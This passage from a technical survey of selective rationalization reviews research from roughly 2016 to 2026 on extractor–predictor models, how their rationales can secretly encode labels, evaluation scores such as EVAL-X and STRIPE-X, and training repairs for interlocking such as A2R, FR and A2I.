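| Share of selection changes at the replaced word itself | 78.3% | 29.6% |

The more accurate model was less stable, and over 70% of its selection changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away from it. Most altered rationales gained or lost only one word. In the 2016 design, the changes mostly affected the replaced word itself. This is less troubling because the cause is visible, even though an extractor that selects *story* but not *narrative* is inconsistent.

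Part of the difference between the models may come from how the researchers counted selected words. HardKuma can pass a word on at partial strength, and they treated a word as selected at any strength above zero, so a tiny change in strength could add a word to the selection or remove one. Some replacements, such as *have* for *has*, also broke the grammar. The comparison included only one model of each type, so it cannot show that greater accuracy generally reduces stability.

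The researchers then tested whether people could learn to anticipate the extractor. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of how HardKuma or the 2016 design had selected words before and after a replacement. For each of 20 new sentences, they tried to tell the real pair of rationales from a mismatched one. They got 45 of 80 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 16% of the time, so the result is not good evidence that the students had learned to anticipate the extractor. However, the test was small and gave them few examples to learn from.

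### Whether selection should come first

The two groups agree about the extractor but draw opposite conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg want the model to predict before anything is selected. Zheng and colleagues want selection to come first, with an extractor that collects all the relevant evidence, whichever label it supports, and a predictor that then weighs it. This would need an extractor that people can understand, which they do not offer. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that selecting first could produce a real summary if the extractor had no access to the prediction task, but they say no existing model met that condition. FRESH does not meet it either, since its extractor learns from a classifier trained on the labels.

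Zheng and colleagues object that predict-select-verify runs the predictor on texts with words missing, a problem that also affects the ERASER scores. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. If a test replaces the word with a filler symbol the classifier has never seen, the classifier's output depends largely on things like its random starting parameters, not on anything it learned about sentiment.

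Their remedy is to add a second copy of every training text with most of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Jacovi and Goldberg had already trained their own predictor on some randomly highlighted texts, so the objection is weaker against their version than against a classifier trained only on whole texts.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, build the verification into training. Their network reads the full text and returns a label and a selection of words, then processes the selected words in a second pass. The loss is the sum of the prediction error, a penalty when the second pass gives a different label from the first, and a penalty for long selections. On IMDB, the network selected 29% of the text, and the second pass gave the same label for 98% of the reviews. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower than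 with ordinary training.

These figures depend on what replaces the hidden words. The network above was given a filler symbol in their place. Another version, trained with random words instead, selected 50% of the text and reproduced the label for 96% of reviews. Verification can therefore be reliable with a small loss of accuracy, but the rationales are long, and the first pass's decision can still depend on words outside them.

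### What the bottleneck still guarantees

The obvious reply to both papers is that knowing exactly what the predictor received is useful, and *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* claims only that FRESH provides this knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg had proposed earlier in 2020 that faithfulness be treated as a matter of degree, and on that view this partial guarantee has some value.

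How useful a visible rationale is depends on its purpose. The FRESH paper mentions checking whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. If the rationale contains no gendered words, the predictor did not receive any, but the extractor may still have used them to select the rationale. A better check is to change the gendered words in the full text and see whether the final label changes. This works equally well for a classifier without an extractor.

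There is better evidence that rationales help people find relevant text. The FRESH team asked people to classify 100 texts from each of two datasets after reading only an unbroken rationale:

| Source of the rationale | Film reviews, correct | Reading comprehension, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH | 92% | 69% |
| 2016 design | 88% | 57% |
| Random passage of the same length | 84% | 65% |

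The readers did not know of any code, so they must have relied on the meaning of the words. The film-review rationales clearly contained evidence, though a random passage was nearly as useful. In reading comprehension, FRESH was only slightly better than random selection, and the 2016 design was worse. This test also would not expose Zheng and colleagues' disguised black box, because readers could easily classify its strongly positive or negative words.

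Selection can also protect the predictor from misleading sentences inserted into the input, whether or not anyone understands how the extractor chooses text. Under the strongest attacks in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, many of the models that select text first lost less than 10% of their performance, compared with 11 to 27% for models that read everything. The protection depended heavily on the wording and position of the inserted sentence.

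## 2021 to 2024: proof that joint training rewards encoding, and tests that detect it

L2X, the 2018 method that passes a fixed number of features to its predictor, can recognize handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues got this result in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), using MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each. A network given the whole image was 97.8% accurate. The selected pixel can be a black background pixel, which looks the same whatever the digit is, so the predictor has to rely on the pixel's position. The extractor chooses that position after recognizing the digit.

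Earlier work had shown that such codes are possible and that joint training keeps an existing code. Jethani and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the best solution to joint training must be an extreme code of this kind.

### At most one selected feature

Their first lemma is about joint training with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

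The proof relies on counting the masks that select at most one feature. With D features, there are D + 1 of them, because one selects nothing and D select a single feature. If there are at most D classes, the extractor can reserve a different one of these masks for each class. The digits, for example, have ten classes and 785 such masks. The extractor works out the class from the full input and chooses the matching mask, and the predictor can then always be right by learning which mask stands for which class. A solution that selects two or more features for some inputs cannot predict any better and incurs a higher penalty, so it isn't optimal.

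A single selected feature may determine the label by itself, without any encoding. But no single pixel distinguishes ten digits, and few reviews depend on one word, so perfect prediction from one feature usually means that the choice of feature encodes the label.

Another lemma extends the argument to labels that the input doesn't fully determine. The extractor needs a separate mask for each set of class probabilities it conveys. A beer review of 145 words has 1 + 145 + 10,440 = 10,586 masks that select at most two words. Selecting at most two words is therefore enough to convey the probability of a positive rating to almost four decimal places, whatever the words mean.

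Like the earlier calculations, the lemmas describe the best solution, which training may not reach. In the digit experiments, INVASE, the 2019 method that selects a varying number of features, chose much the same pixels for every digit. Jethani and colleagues attributed this to poor optimization.

### Features that decide which other features matter

The second problem is easier to overlook because the selected features are real evidence. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin in the blood indicates injury to the heart, so images of the heart are informative. If the level is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful.

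An extractor can select only the heart image or only the X-ray, depending on the troponin value. The kind of image then identifies the case, so the predictor doesn't need the troponin value. A doctor would probably accept the heart image as a reason but would not learn that the troponin value had made it relevant.

Jethani and colleagues call such a value a *control flow feature*. In their lemma, they assume that this feature only decides which group of other features matters, and that the groups differ. They then compare two extractors, one that selects the control flow feature and the relevant group, and one that selects only the group. Because the groups differ, the choice of group reveals which case applies, so both extractors allow equally good predictions. The second selects fewer features, so it scores better in joint training.

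### Why retraining does not help

Training a new predictor on the selected features can miss encoding, even though the new predictor wasn't trained jointly with the extractor. If the extractor selects one pixel for every image of a 3 and another for every image of an 8, it does so in the new predictor's training data too, so the new predictor learns the code just as the old one did. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR, a 2019 test that removes features and retrains the model. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) likewise describes the problem as common in methods that rely on a retrained predictor. FRESH, which trains its final predictor on the extracted words, is one such method.

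A classifier trained on complete inputs does not learn the code, but testing it on selected features gives it unfamiliar inputs, as with the ERASER scores. Jethani and colleagues designed their evaluator, EVAL-X, to avoid both problems. They train it on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the input's content. The random mask carries no information about the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the evaluator's output equals the true probability of each label given the kept values. To test an extractor, they give its selections to EVAL-X and measure how much accuracy falls.

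Their own method, REAL-X, uses the same idea in training. Its predictor learns only from random selections of features, while its extractor learns to select a few features that let the predictor get the label right. The extractor's choices never influence the predictor's training, so the two cannot develop a code together. For comparison, the team built BASE-X, which trains its extractor in the same way but trains the predictor jointly with it.

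| Method | Accuracy on digits, own predictor | Accuracy on digits, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator does hardly better than guessing among ten digits when it sees only the pixels L2X selects. REAL-X's own predictor is less accurate than L2X's, but the pixels REAL-X selects contain far more evidence. Some of REAL-X's lead in the last column comes from training against the same kind of predictor that the test uses.

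The artificial tables are a more independent check, because the relevant features are known. Each table has eleven features, and the eleventh controls which of the others determine the label. REAL-X selected this feature in every case, INVASE in 38 to 47% of cases and L2X in 24 to 62%. On the first table, INVASE was slightly more accurate than REAL-X when each was scored with its own predictor (71.3% vs. 70.1%), but less accurate when both were scored with EVAL-X (66.8% vs. 68.6%). However, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selection on that table, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

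The last test used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X all predicted the diagnosis with at least 73% accuracy, but EVAL-X reached only 52 to 54% with their selections, which is close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected parts were enough for a diagnosis. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The methods could select different amounts of each image, which may have affected the ranking. The radiologists also judged only what the selected parts contained, so their ranking doesn't show how the extractor chose them.

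### A definition of encoding

Two groups published nearly the same formal definition in 2024: Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, and Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Let v be a selection and x_v the values of the selected features. Let E_v be 1 if the extractor makes this selection and 0 if it makes another. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

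p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v)

In words, someone who already knows the selected values learns more about the label from also knowing that the extractor selected them. Here y is either the label in the data or the output of a model, depending on which one the explanation is about.

Puli and colleagues give an example that fits the troponin case, with three independent yes-or-no features. Suppose each feature is "yes" half the time. If troponin is abnormal, the outcome matches the heart image 90% of the time, and otherwise it matches the X-ray 90% of the time. Among all patients with a bad heart image, 70% die: 90% of those with abnormal troponin and 50% of the others. But if the extractor selects the heart image only when troponin is abnormal, 90% of the patients for whom it selects a bad heart image die. The increase from 70% to 90% comes from the selection, not the image.

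The definition also covers Jacovi and Goldberg's film review about Iran, where knowing that the extractor selected *disappointed* makes a negative label more likely than the word alone does. The definition involves only the extractor and the data, so an explanation can be encoding even if the predictor never uses the extra information. This makes it broader than the idea of a code passed between two networks.

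### Which scores detect it

Puli and colleagues say that a score detects encoding *weakly* if no explanation with encoding can get the best possible score. It detects encoding *strongly* if every explanation without encoding scores higher than every explanation with it.

ROAR fails even the weak requirement. It deletes the selected features, retrains a model on the rest and gives a high score if the model then predicts badly. In the troponin example, deleting the heart image when troponin is abnormal leaves the X-ray and the troponin value, which together carry no information about the outcome, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score. The leftover predictor from 2019 would miss the encoding for the same reason. Puli and colleagues prove the same for a score they call FRESH, which also predicts from the leftover features. The original FRESH trains on the selected features instead,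 but it fails on this example too, because a predictor that repeats the value it receives is right 90% of the time, the most any model can achieve.

EVAL-X detects encoding weakly. An explanation can get the best score only if the selected values alone support the same prediction as the full input, in which case the fact that they were selected adds no information. But a limit on length can make that score unattainable, and then an explanation that encodes may score higher than one that does not.

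Puli and colleagues therefore add a penalty. Their ENCODE-METER is the average mutual information between the label and E_v, given the selected values, and it is zero only if there is no encoding. The new score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus α times this quantity, with α = 20 in their experiments. For the troponin example, with EVAL-X measured as the average log-probability of the true label, the scores in bits are:

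| Selection | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the relevant image | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Always the heart image | −0.88 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Only the relevant image | −0.64 | 0.147 | −3.57 |

If only one feature is allowed, EVAL-X scores the encoding selection in the last row higher than the non-encoding one above it, and STRIPE-X reverses the order. An explanation without encoding cannot score below −H(Y), which is −1 bit here, so a lower score indicates encoding.

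REAL-X, which is trained to raise the EVAL-X score, has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it made the encoding selection for at least 80% of the simulated inputs. In the tests by Jethani and colleagues, it could also select the deciding feature. Rationales usually have strict length limits, so the restricted case is more relevant to text.

As with FRESH, training the predictor separately does not stop the extractor from predicting the label before it selects words. Zheng and colleagues' disguised black box, for example, would do well with a predictor trained on random words. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a related effect in which explanations computed for the predicted class make that class look more likely than it is.

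The tests on images used a similar arrangement. Each picture had two colored patches and two photographs of a cat or a dog, and the color decided which photograph determined the label. These scores use natural logarithms, so the threshold for STRIPE-X is −0.69, and 0.69 is the best ROAR score:

| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and the relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
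| Always the lower photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the full prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Upper or lower color patch, as a code for the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding selections (the last three rows) below both non-encoding ones. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected only the relevant photograph in every picture.

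Puli and colleagues also tested explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each short review described the reviewer's day with one adjective and a film with another, and a closing sentence sometimes told the reader to swap them. The researchers asked the model for the film's sentiment and all the words it had looked at. In more than 70% of cases, the model named the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

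The guarantee for STRIPE-X is weaker than the word "strongly" suggests. A large enough α exists for any given pair of explanations, but weaker encoding requires a larger α. For an evenly split label, α = 20 is certain to be enough only if the ENCODE-METER is above 0.05 bits. STRIPE-X can also rank an uninformative explanation above one that shows real evidence. Always selecting the troponin value, which alone predicts nothing, scores −1 bit, which is higher than the score for selecting the relevant image.

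### The price of selecting without encoding

Oosterhuis and colleagues required that an extractor never encode and that its selections not reveal the values of unselected features. They proved that an extractor meets both conditions exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it selects.

This is very restrictive. Suppose there are two features, any combination of their values can occur, and the extractor must select exactly one feature. Let p₁(x₁) be the probability of selecting the first and p₂(x₂) the probability of selecting the second. These must add up to 1 for every input. Changing x₁ does not change p₂, so it cannot change p₁ either. The same holds for x₂, so the extractor must use the same selection probabilities for every input.

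Their method, SUWR, selects features one step at a time, and each step depends only on the values already selected. The first choice therefore can't depend on any of the input's values. For a beer review, SUWR would choose the first word by its position alone, whereas an ordinary extractor can select the sentence about color immediately because it processes the whole review first.

To test whether existing methods encode, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated how well any method could predict without encoding on a small artificial problem with ten features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all did better than this limit, so all four must have been encoding. In that experiment, every method trained on all possible inputs. In another, with separate test data and tables like those of Jethani and colleagues, SUWR predicted better than all four. Oosterhuis and colleagues think encoding gives a model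 more ways to overfit, in which case avoiding it can also improve accuracy on new cases.

### How far to trust the evaluator

EVAL-X has to predict well from every possible selection, and the number of selections doubles with each additional feature. With eleven features there are 2,048, few enough for Jethani and colleagues to train a separate model for each. They compared these models' results with EVAL-X's using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EVAL-X underestimated AUROC by at most 0.027, and REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations, but L2X and INVASE swapped ranks on one of the three tables.

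Such a check is impossible for text. Keeping each word with a probability of 50% leaves about 73 words of an average beer review, and almost never fewer than 50, while a rationale at a selection rate of 10% has about 15. An evaluator trained this way would almost never have been trained on an input that short. It would almost never have been trained on a single pixel either, but the conclusion about L2X still holds because a black background pixel cannot identify a digit. Puli and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training the evaluator on the explanation method's own selections, assigned to inputs at random.

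An extractor can also encode the label by exploiting an evaluator's mistakes. In another example by Puli and colleagues, two features are noise, but a badly trained evaluator predicts "yes" from one and "no" from the other. An extractor that selects the first feature for every "yes" and the second for every "no" gets a perfect score. REAL-X trains its extractor against a predictor of this kind, so it would reward the extractor for exploiting such mistakes. Puli and colleagues also found that measuring EVAL-X by accuracy or AUROC, as in the 2021 experiments, can give encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one. A large fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence of encoding, but encoding can also occur without one.

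In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) confirmed that REAL-X always finds the deciding feature in the artificial tables, while INVASE and L2X select it in only about 51% and 58% of cases. But they consider REAL-X's predictor hard to train. On credit-card data with strongly correlated features and artificial labels, REAL-X found as few as 48% of the relevant features.

The alternative in *Hide&Seek* keeps joint training but changes what the predictor receives in place of the hidden features. L2X and INVASE replace them with zeros, which show the predictor which features are hidden. *Hide&Seek* uses random values drawn from the data, so the mask is much harder to detect. *Explainability as statistical inference* had already identified constant fillers as a common weakness and proposed averaging over several random replacements. *Hide&Seek* found the deciding feature almost every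 time and ran in 5 seconds, against 76 for REAL-X. On the credit-card data, it found at least 67% of the relevant features. However, like separate training, random fillers do not stop the extractor from making the decision first.

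## 2021 to 2025: repairing the cooperation between extractor and predictor

Proofs about encoding concern the best possible solution to joint training, but training may not reach it. The extractor and predictor start untrained and learn from each other, and a poor start can leave them with a selection that is bad even by the training objective. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this *interlocking*. The predictor learns to use whatever the extractor selects early on, so the extractor gets the lowest error by selecting the same kind of text again.

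### How the two networks get stuck

Suppose a model has to predict a beer's smell rating. Each review has one sentence about smell, which agrees with the rating 90% of the time, and one about appearance, which agrees 70% of the time. At first the extractor selects the appearance sentence in every review, and a predictor trained on those sentences reaches a loss of 0.88 bits. If the extractor then selects a smell sentence, the predictor, which was not trained on any, might give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. The extractor therefore learns to avoid smell sentences, although a predictor trained on them would have a loss of only 0.47 bits.

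The 2021 paper presents the problem as a game with these example losses:

| | Predictor fitted to the better sentence | Predictor fitted to the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor selects the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

Once both networks have settled on the worse sentence, their loss is 2. If only the extractor switches, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both switch together. Staying with the worse sentence is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because neither network can lower the loss by switching alone.

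Changing the extractor gradually doesn't help either. If the extractor selects the better sentence half of the time, the better of these two predictors has an average loss of 6. The loss peaks at 7.3 when the extractor selects that sentence two thirds of the time, and falls toward 1 only beyond that point. The paper proves that the loss is *concave* in the selection probabilities if the predictor is the best one for each setting. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight-line function of the probabilities. Taking the lowest of many straight lines at each point gives a curve that never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the extractor always makes the same choice.

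However, a straight line is also concave, and it has no trap. A predictor that had learned to use both sentences equally well would give a loss that falls steadily from 2 to 1. The theorem therefore shows that traps are possible, but whether one exists depends on how badly the predictor handles text it rarely receives.

### A second predictor that reads everything

Attention avoids the problem because it gives every sentence some weight, so the predictor keeps learning about all of them. Under certain assumptions, the loss is then convex rather than concave and has a single minimum. But at that minimum both sentences usually contribute to the prediction, so the weights don't show which text the prediction could do without.

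The remedy in the 2021 paper, A2R (short for "attention to rationale"), combines the two designs. The extractor gives each part of the text a weight. A soft predictor reads the whole text with these weights, while a rationale predictor reads only the parts with the highest weights. Their losses are

rationale predictor: L_r + λD

extractor and soft predictor: L_a + λD

where L_r and L_a are the two predictors' cross-entropies and D measures how much their predictions differ. The extractor learns mainly from the soft predictor, which has seen all the text, so an early mistake does not cut it off from better evidence. The term D keeps it from relying on weights that work only when the whole text is available. After training, the team discards the soft predictor, so the finished model keeps the guarantee about what its predictor receives.

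To provoke interlocking, the team first trained the rationale predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained the whole model to predict smell or palate.

| Aspect | Epochs on first sentences | 2016 design, accuracy | 2016 design, F1 | A2R, accuracy | A2R, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 10 | 82.6% | 61.5 | 84.5% | 69.2 |
| Smell | 20 | 76.8% | 11.0 | 80.0% | 46.3 |
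| Palate | 10 | 77.3% | 5.5 | 82.8% | 45.5 |
| Palate | 20 | 75.6% | 0.6 | 76.7% | 0.6 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. A2R recovered in every case except the last, where even a version with λ set to zero selected the first sentence 97.3% of the time. That version should not be subject to interlocking, so the team suspects that the long pretraining left the predictor with almost no gradient to learn from.

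In another test, the team added a comma or full stop to the first sentence, choosing the mark so that it agreed with the palate label 80% of the time. The 2016 design and A2R then had similar accuracy, 82.0% and 83.6%, but their F1 scores were 0.6 and 43.5.

On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 for appearance. This pattern fits the explanation, because the 2016 design, when trained on smell or palate, selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during its first seven epochs. The team saw no similar behavior for appearance. Accuracy rose by less than one point on all three aspects.

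*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking and needs a well-chosen λ. The A2R team found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue more broadly that all such repairs only reduce interlocking. They train the two networks separately and search for a good extractor with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines many candidates instead of following a gradient from one starting point. This directly addresses the problem of a poor starting point. But a better search for the lowest prediction error can also find a code, since a code may have the lowest error.

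### Bringing in the full text

Several other repairs also give the predictor information from the text that the extractor left out. In *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) require the predictor to process a rationale much as it processes the full text. They compare the predictor's internal features for a batch of full texts with those for the corresponding rationales, and penalize differences in the features' averages, variances and higher moments. They also train a separate classifier on full texts. If it gives a review an 80% chance of being positive, the predictor should give about the same probability from the rationale.

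Both penalties train only the predictor, so they help the extractor indirectly, by improving the feedback it receives. Adding them to the 2019 method that selects a rationale for each class raised F1 on beer reviews from 59.9 to 64.7 for appearance, from 40.1 to 54.3 for smell and from 50.9 to 51.7 for palate. In this comparison, both methods gave the extractor the true label. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalties from their own model at a selection rate of about 16%, F1 for smell fell from 53.4 to 36.8.

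Matching the full-text classifier's output does not rule out encoding, though, because the extractor can signal that classifier's guess through its choice of words, making it easy for the predictor to give the same answer.

In *FR*, Liu and colleagues instead let the extractor and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into numerical representations. Only their last layers differ. The extractor's layer gives each word a probability of selection, and the predictor's layer gives the label. The encoder processes the full text when the model selects words and only the rationale when it predicts. Both tasks use what the encoder learns from either one, so neither network can learn much faster than the other.

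They compared this design with the two repairs from 2021. The figures are F1 scores:

| Method | Beer appearance | Beer smell | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| Distribution matching | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| A2R | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
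| *FR* | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |

*FR* has the best rationales throughout, while both older repairs do worse on palate than the design they were meant to improve. The comparison may be unfair to A2R, because Liu and colleagues rebuilt it to select single words instead of sentences. On hotel location, the 2016 design has the highest reported accuracy, 97.5% against 93.5% for *FR*, but its F1 is ten points lower.

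The paper also gives a proof that a fully trained *FR* model makes the same prediction for every uninformative rationale, which would make punctuation codes useless, but one step does not hold. Adding an uninformative word should not change which other words are selected, and the paper concludes from this that the representations of those other words cannot change either. But the last layer reduces each representation from many numbers to one, so different representations can give the same result. If the layer added two numbers, for example, 3 and 1 would give the same result as 2 and 2.

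The experiments are better evidence. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with first sentences, *FR* reached an F1 of 52.9 for palate after 20 epochs, compared with 0.6 for both A2R and the 2016 design. With the planted first-word code, *FR* reached an F1 of 51.0, compared with 8.8 for the 2016 design, although its accuracy, 84.8%, was about three points lower. The code still lowered *FR*'s F1 by 16 points.

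*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, from the same group, introduces DAR, which trains a predictor on full texts and then freezes it. The extractor must select words that lead both this frozen predictor and the ordinary one to the right label. The paper reports better overlap with the words humans marked than earlier methods achieved. The frozen predictor cannot learn that a hyphen means "negative", so inventing such a code does not help the extractor satisfy it. However, the frozen predictor has to classify fragments after training only on whole texts. DAR also does not prevent the extractor from predicting the label first and then selecting the most positive or most negative words to match.

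### Slower predictors and more extractors

Interlocking begins when the predictor adapts to selections that the extractor hasn't yet had time to improve. Liu and colleagues tested this in the *FR* paper by training the 2016 design on smell ratings with 25 combinations of extractor and predictor learning rates, which set the size of each training step. With both rates at 0.0005, F1 was 55.7. Reducing only the predictor's rate to a fifth of that raised F1 to 72.9, the highest of the 25 results. F1 was 34.5 when the extractor had the lowest rate tested and the predictor had the highest.

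This repair adds no information and no new parts. In *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to explain why it works. A predictor's *Lipschitz constant* is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a predictor scores a positive rationale 0.9 and a negative one 0.1. If its constant is 2, the two rationales must be at least 0.8/2 = 0.4 apart in meaning, on the chosen measure of distance. If its constant is 8, they need only be 0.1 apart.

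In hotel reviews, randomly selected words from positive and negative reviews were much closer together than the passages people had marked. A predictor with a small constant should therefore have trouble separating the classes unless the extractor selects real evidence. As expected, directly limiting the constant of the predictor's last layer improved the rationales on all three datasets tested. However, the theorem assumes that two rationales far enough apart are probably both informative. This assumption would fail if the extractor signaled the classes with a code whose signals are far apart, such as two unrelated nouns.

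*MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains several extractors with a single predictor, which learns from all their selections. The extractors start with different parameters, so training depends less on any one of them starting with good parameters. Different learning rates keep the selections varied early in training. By the end the extractors should agree, so the finished model keeps only one.

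The argument for this method works like a majority vote. Suppose each extractor has a 60% chance of starting with the real reason instead of a shortcut, and the predictor follows the majority. The risk of following the shortcut falls from 40% with one extractor to 27% with nine, and approaches zero as more are added. If the chance is only 40%, the risk rises from 60% with one extractor to 73% with nine. Liu and colleagues assume that the chance is above 50% because the real reason appears with the label more often than a shortcut does. This assumption is least certain in strongly correlated data, where help is most needed. They report F1 gains of up to 20.9% over earlier methods.

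### Noise in the rationale

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, disrupt the signals between the two networks during training by replacing some of the selected words with random ones before the predictor receives them. They are most likely to replace words common across all texts, and they mostly keep words distinctive of one text. If the extractor uses *the* to signal a negative review, the replacement often removes that signal, so the predictor is less likely to learn it.

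They could not use the beer reviews, because BeerAdvocate had asked for the dataset's removal. They therefore built a new benchmark by training on 40,000 unmarked film reviews and testing on 2,000 that people had marked. Their model was a version of A2R built on BERT, and the results are averages over five runs:

| Data | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise | F1, no noise | F1, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
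| Reading comprehension | 66.1% | 66.4% | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| Factual claims | 82.1% | 78.2% | 36.7 | 39.5 |
| Film reviews from ERASER | 84.0% | 85.7% | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| New film-review benchmark | 82.4% | 87.9% | 27.6 | 33.3 |

Rationales improved on all four datasets, including the one where accuracy fell by about four points. On the new benchmark, the team also tested an extractor whose BERT parameters stayed fixed. Without noise, its F1 was 30.0, compared with 27.6 for the trainable extractor. With noise, the trainable extractor did better, scoring 33.3 against 30.5. This supports the suspicion that powerful extractors find codes more easily, and that noise makes those codes less useful.

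The method assumes that common words are poor evidence, and the trained model sometimes left out *film* even where people had marked it. The best amount of noise also varied between datasets. Noise does little to disrupt a code made of distinctive words, because it usually leaves those words unchanged. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* later compared the two methods on beer reviews, using small recurrent networks. Noise injection had a higher F1 than the 2016 design for appearance (56.2 against 48.8) but a much lower one for palate (46.2 against 58.7).

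### Correlations that the extractor creates

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, a 2025 paper from the group that developed *FR*, examines how meaningless words come to predict the label. Suppose every beer review contains both a full stop and a comma, so the presence of either mark doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the extractor selects the full stop in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones, and the comma in the rest. Of the full stops that reach the predictor, 60% come from positive reviews. The predictor therefore learns to treat a full stop as slightly positive, which rewards the extractor for selecting it in even more positive reviews.

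For a meaningless pattern Z and an extractor g, this means that

P(Y | Z) = P(Y), but P(Y | Z, g) ≠ P(Y)

Two independent variables can become dependent once a third is known. Suppose a bell rings whenever two coins land the same way up. Seeing one coin doesn't normally help you predict the other, but if you know the bell rang, you can infer how the other landed. The extractor corresponds to the bell, because both the text and the labels shaped its parameters. According to the paper, earlier methods overlooked this by treating the selected words as an ordinary sample from the data. This is the same dependence that defines encoding, and the paper adds an account of how it can grow during training from a small accidental imbalance.

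As evidence, the team trained an extractor only to meet the limits on length and fragmentation, so it selected an arbitrary 10% of each smell review. A predictor trained on these words reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on the full texts. But when the full-text predictor was given the same arbitrary words, its accuracy was only about 58%. The team concludes that the words contained little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned to treat trivial patterns as signs of the label.

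Memorization better explains the 95%. Such a selection contains about 14 words of an average beer review, which is usually enough to distinguish it from every other review, so a neural network can learn the label for each one. The extractor received neither labels nor the predictor's error, so it could not learn to select differently for the two classes. If it had created a correlation anyway, that correlation would also have helped on new reviews, because the same extractor selects their words. But the predictor did poorly on the validation reviews, and the paper itself attributes this to overfitting. The 58% is also hard to interpret, because the full-text predictor had never learned from fragments.

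The experiment does show that a predictor can fit meaningless selections almost perfectly, and so give an extractor misleading feedback. The code planted in the *FR* experiments is more convincing evidence that a code can carry over to new reviews.

### An attacker that exposes the code

The remedy, called A2I, adds an attacker, which is a second extractor with the opposite aim. It selects words from each review that lead the predictor to the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. Training then alternates between two steps:

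1. The attacker learns to select words that make the predictor choose the wrong class.
2. The extractor and predictor train together as usual, while the predictor also learns to give every class the same probability when it reads the attacker's selection.

The second step corrects only the predictor, but the extractor then gets less reward for the code. The earlier example, in which a code is 95% accurate and honest words are 90% accurate, shows how much less. Take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, with a full stop as the signal for "positive". The extractor selects it in 95 positive reviews and 5 negative ones, and the attacker can select it in all 100 negative ones, where the predictor should answer 50%. The predictor's best answer to a full stop is therefore

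(95 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 100 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.725

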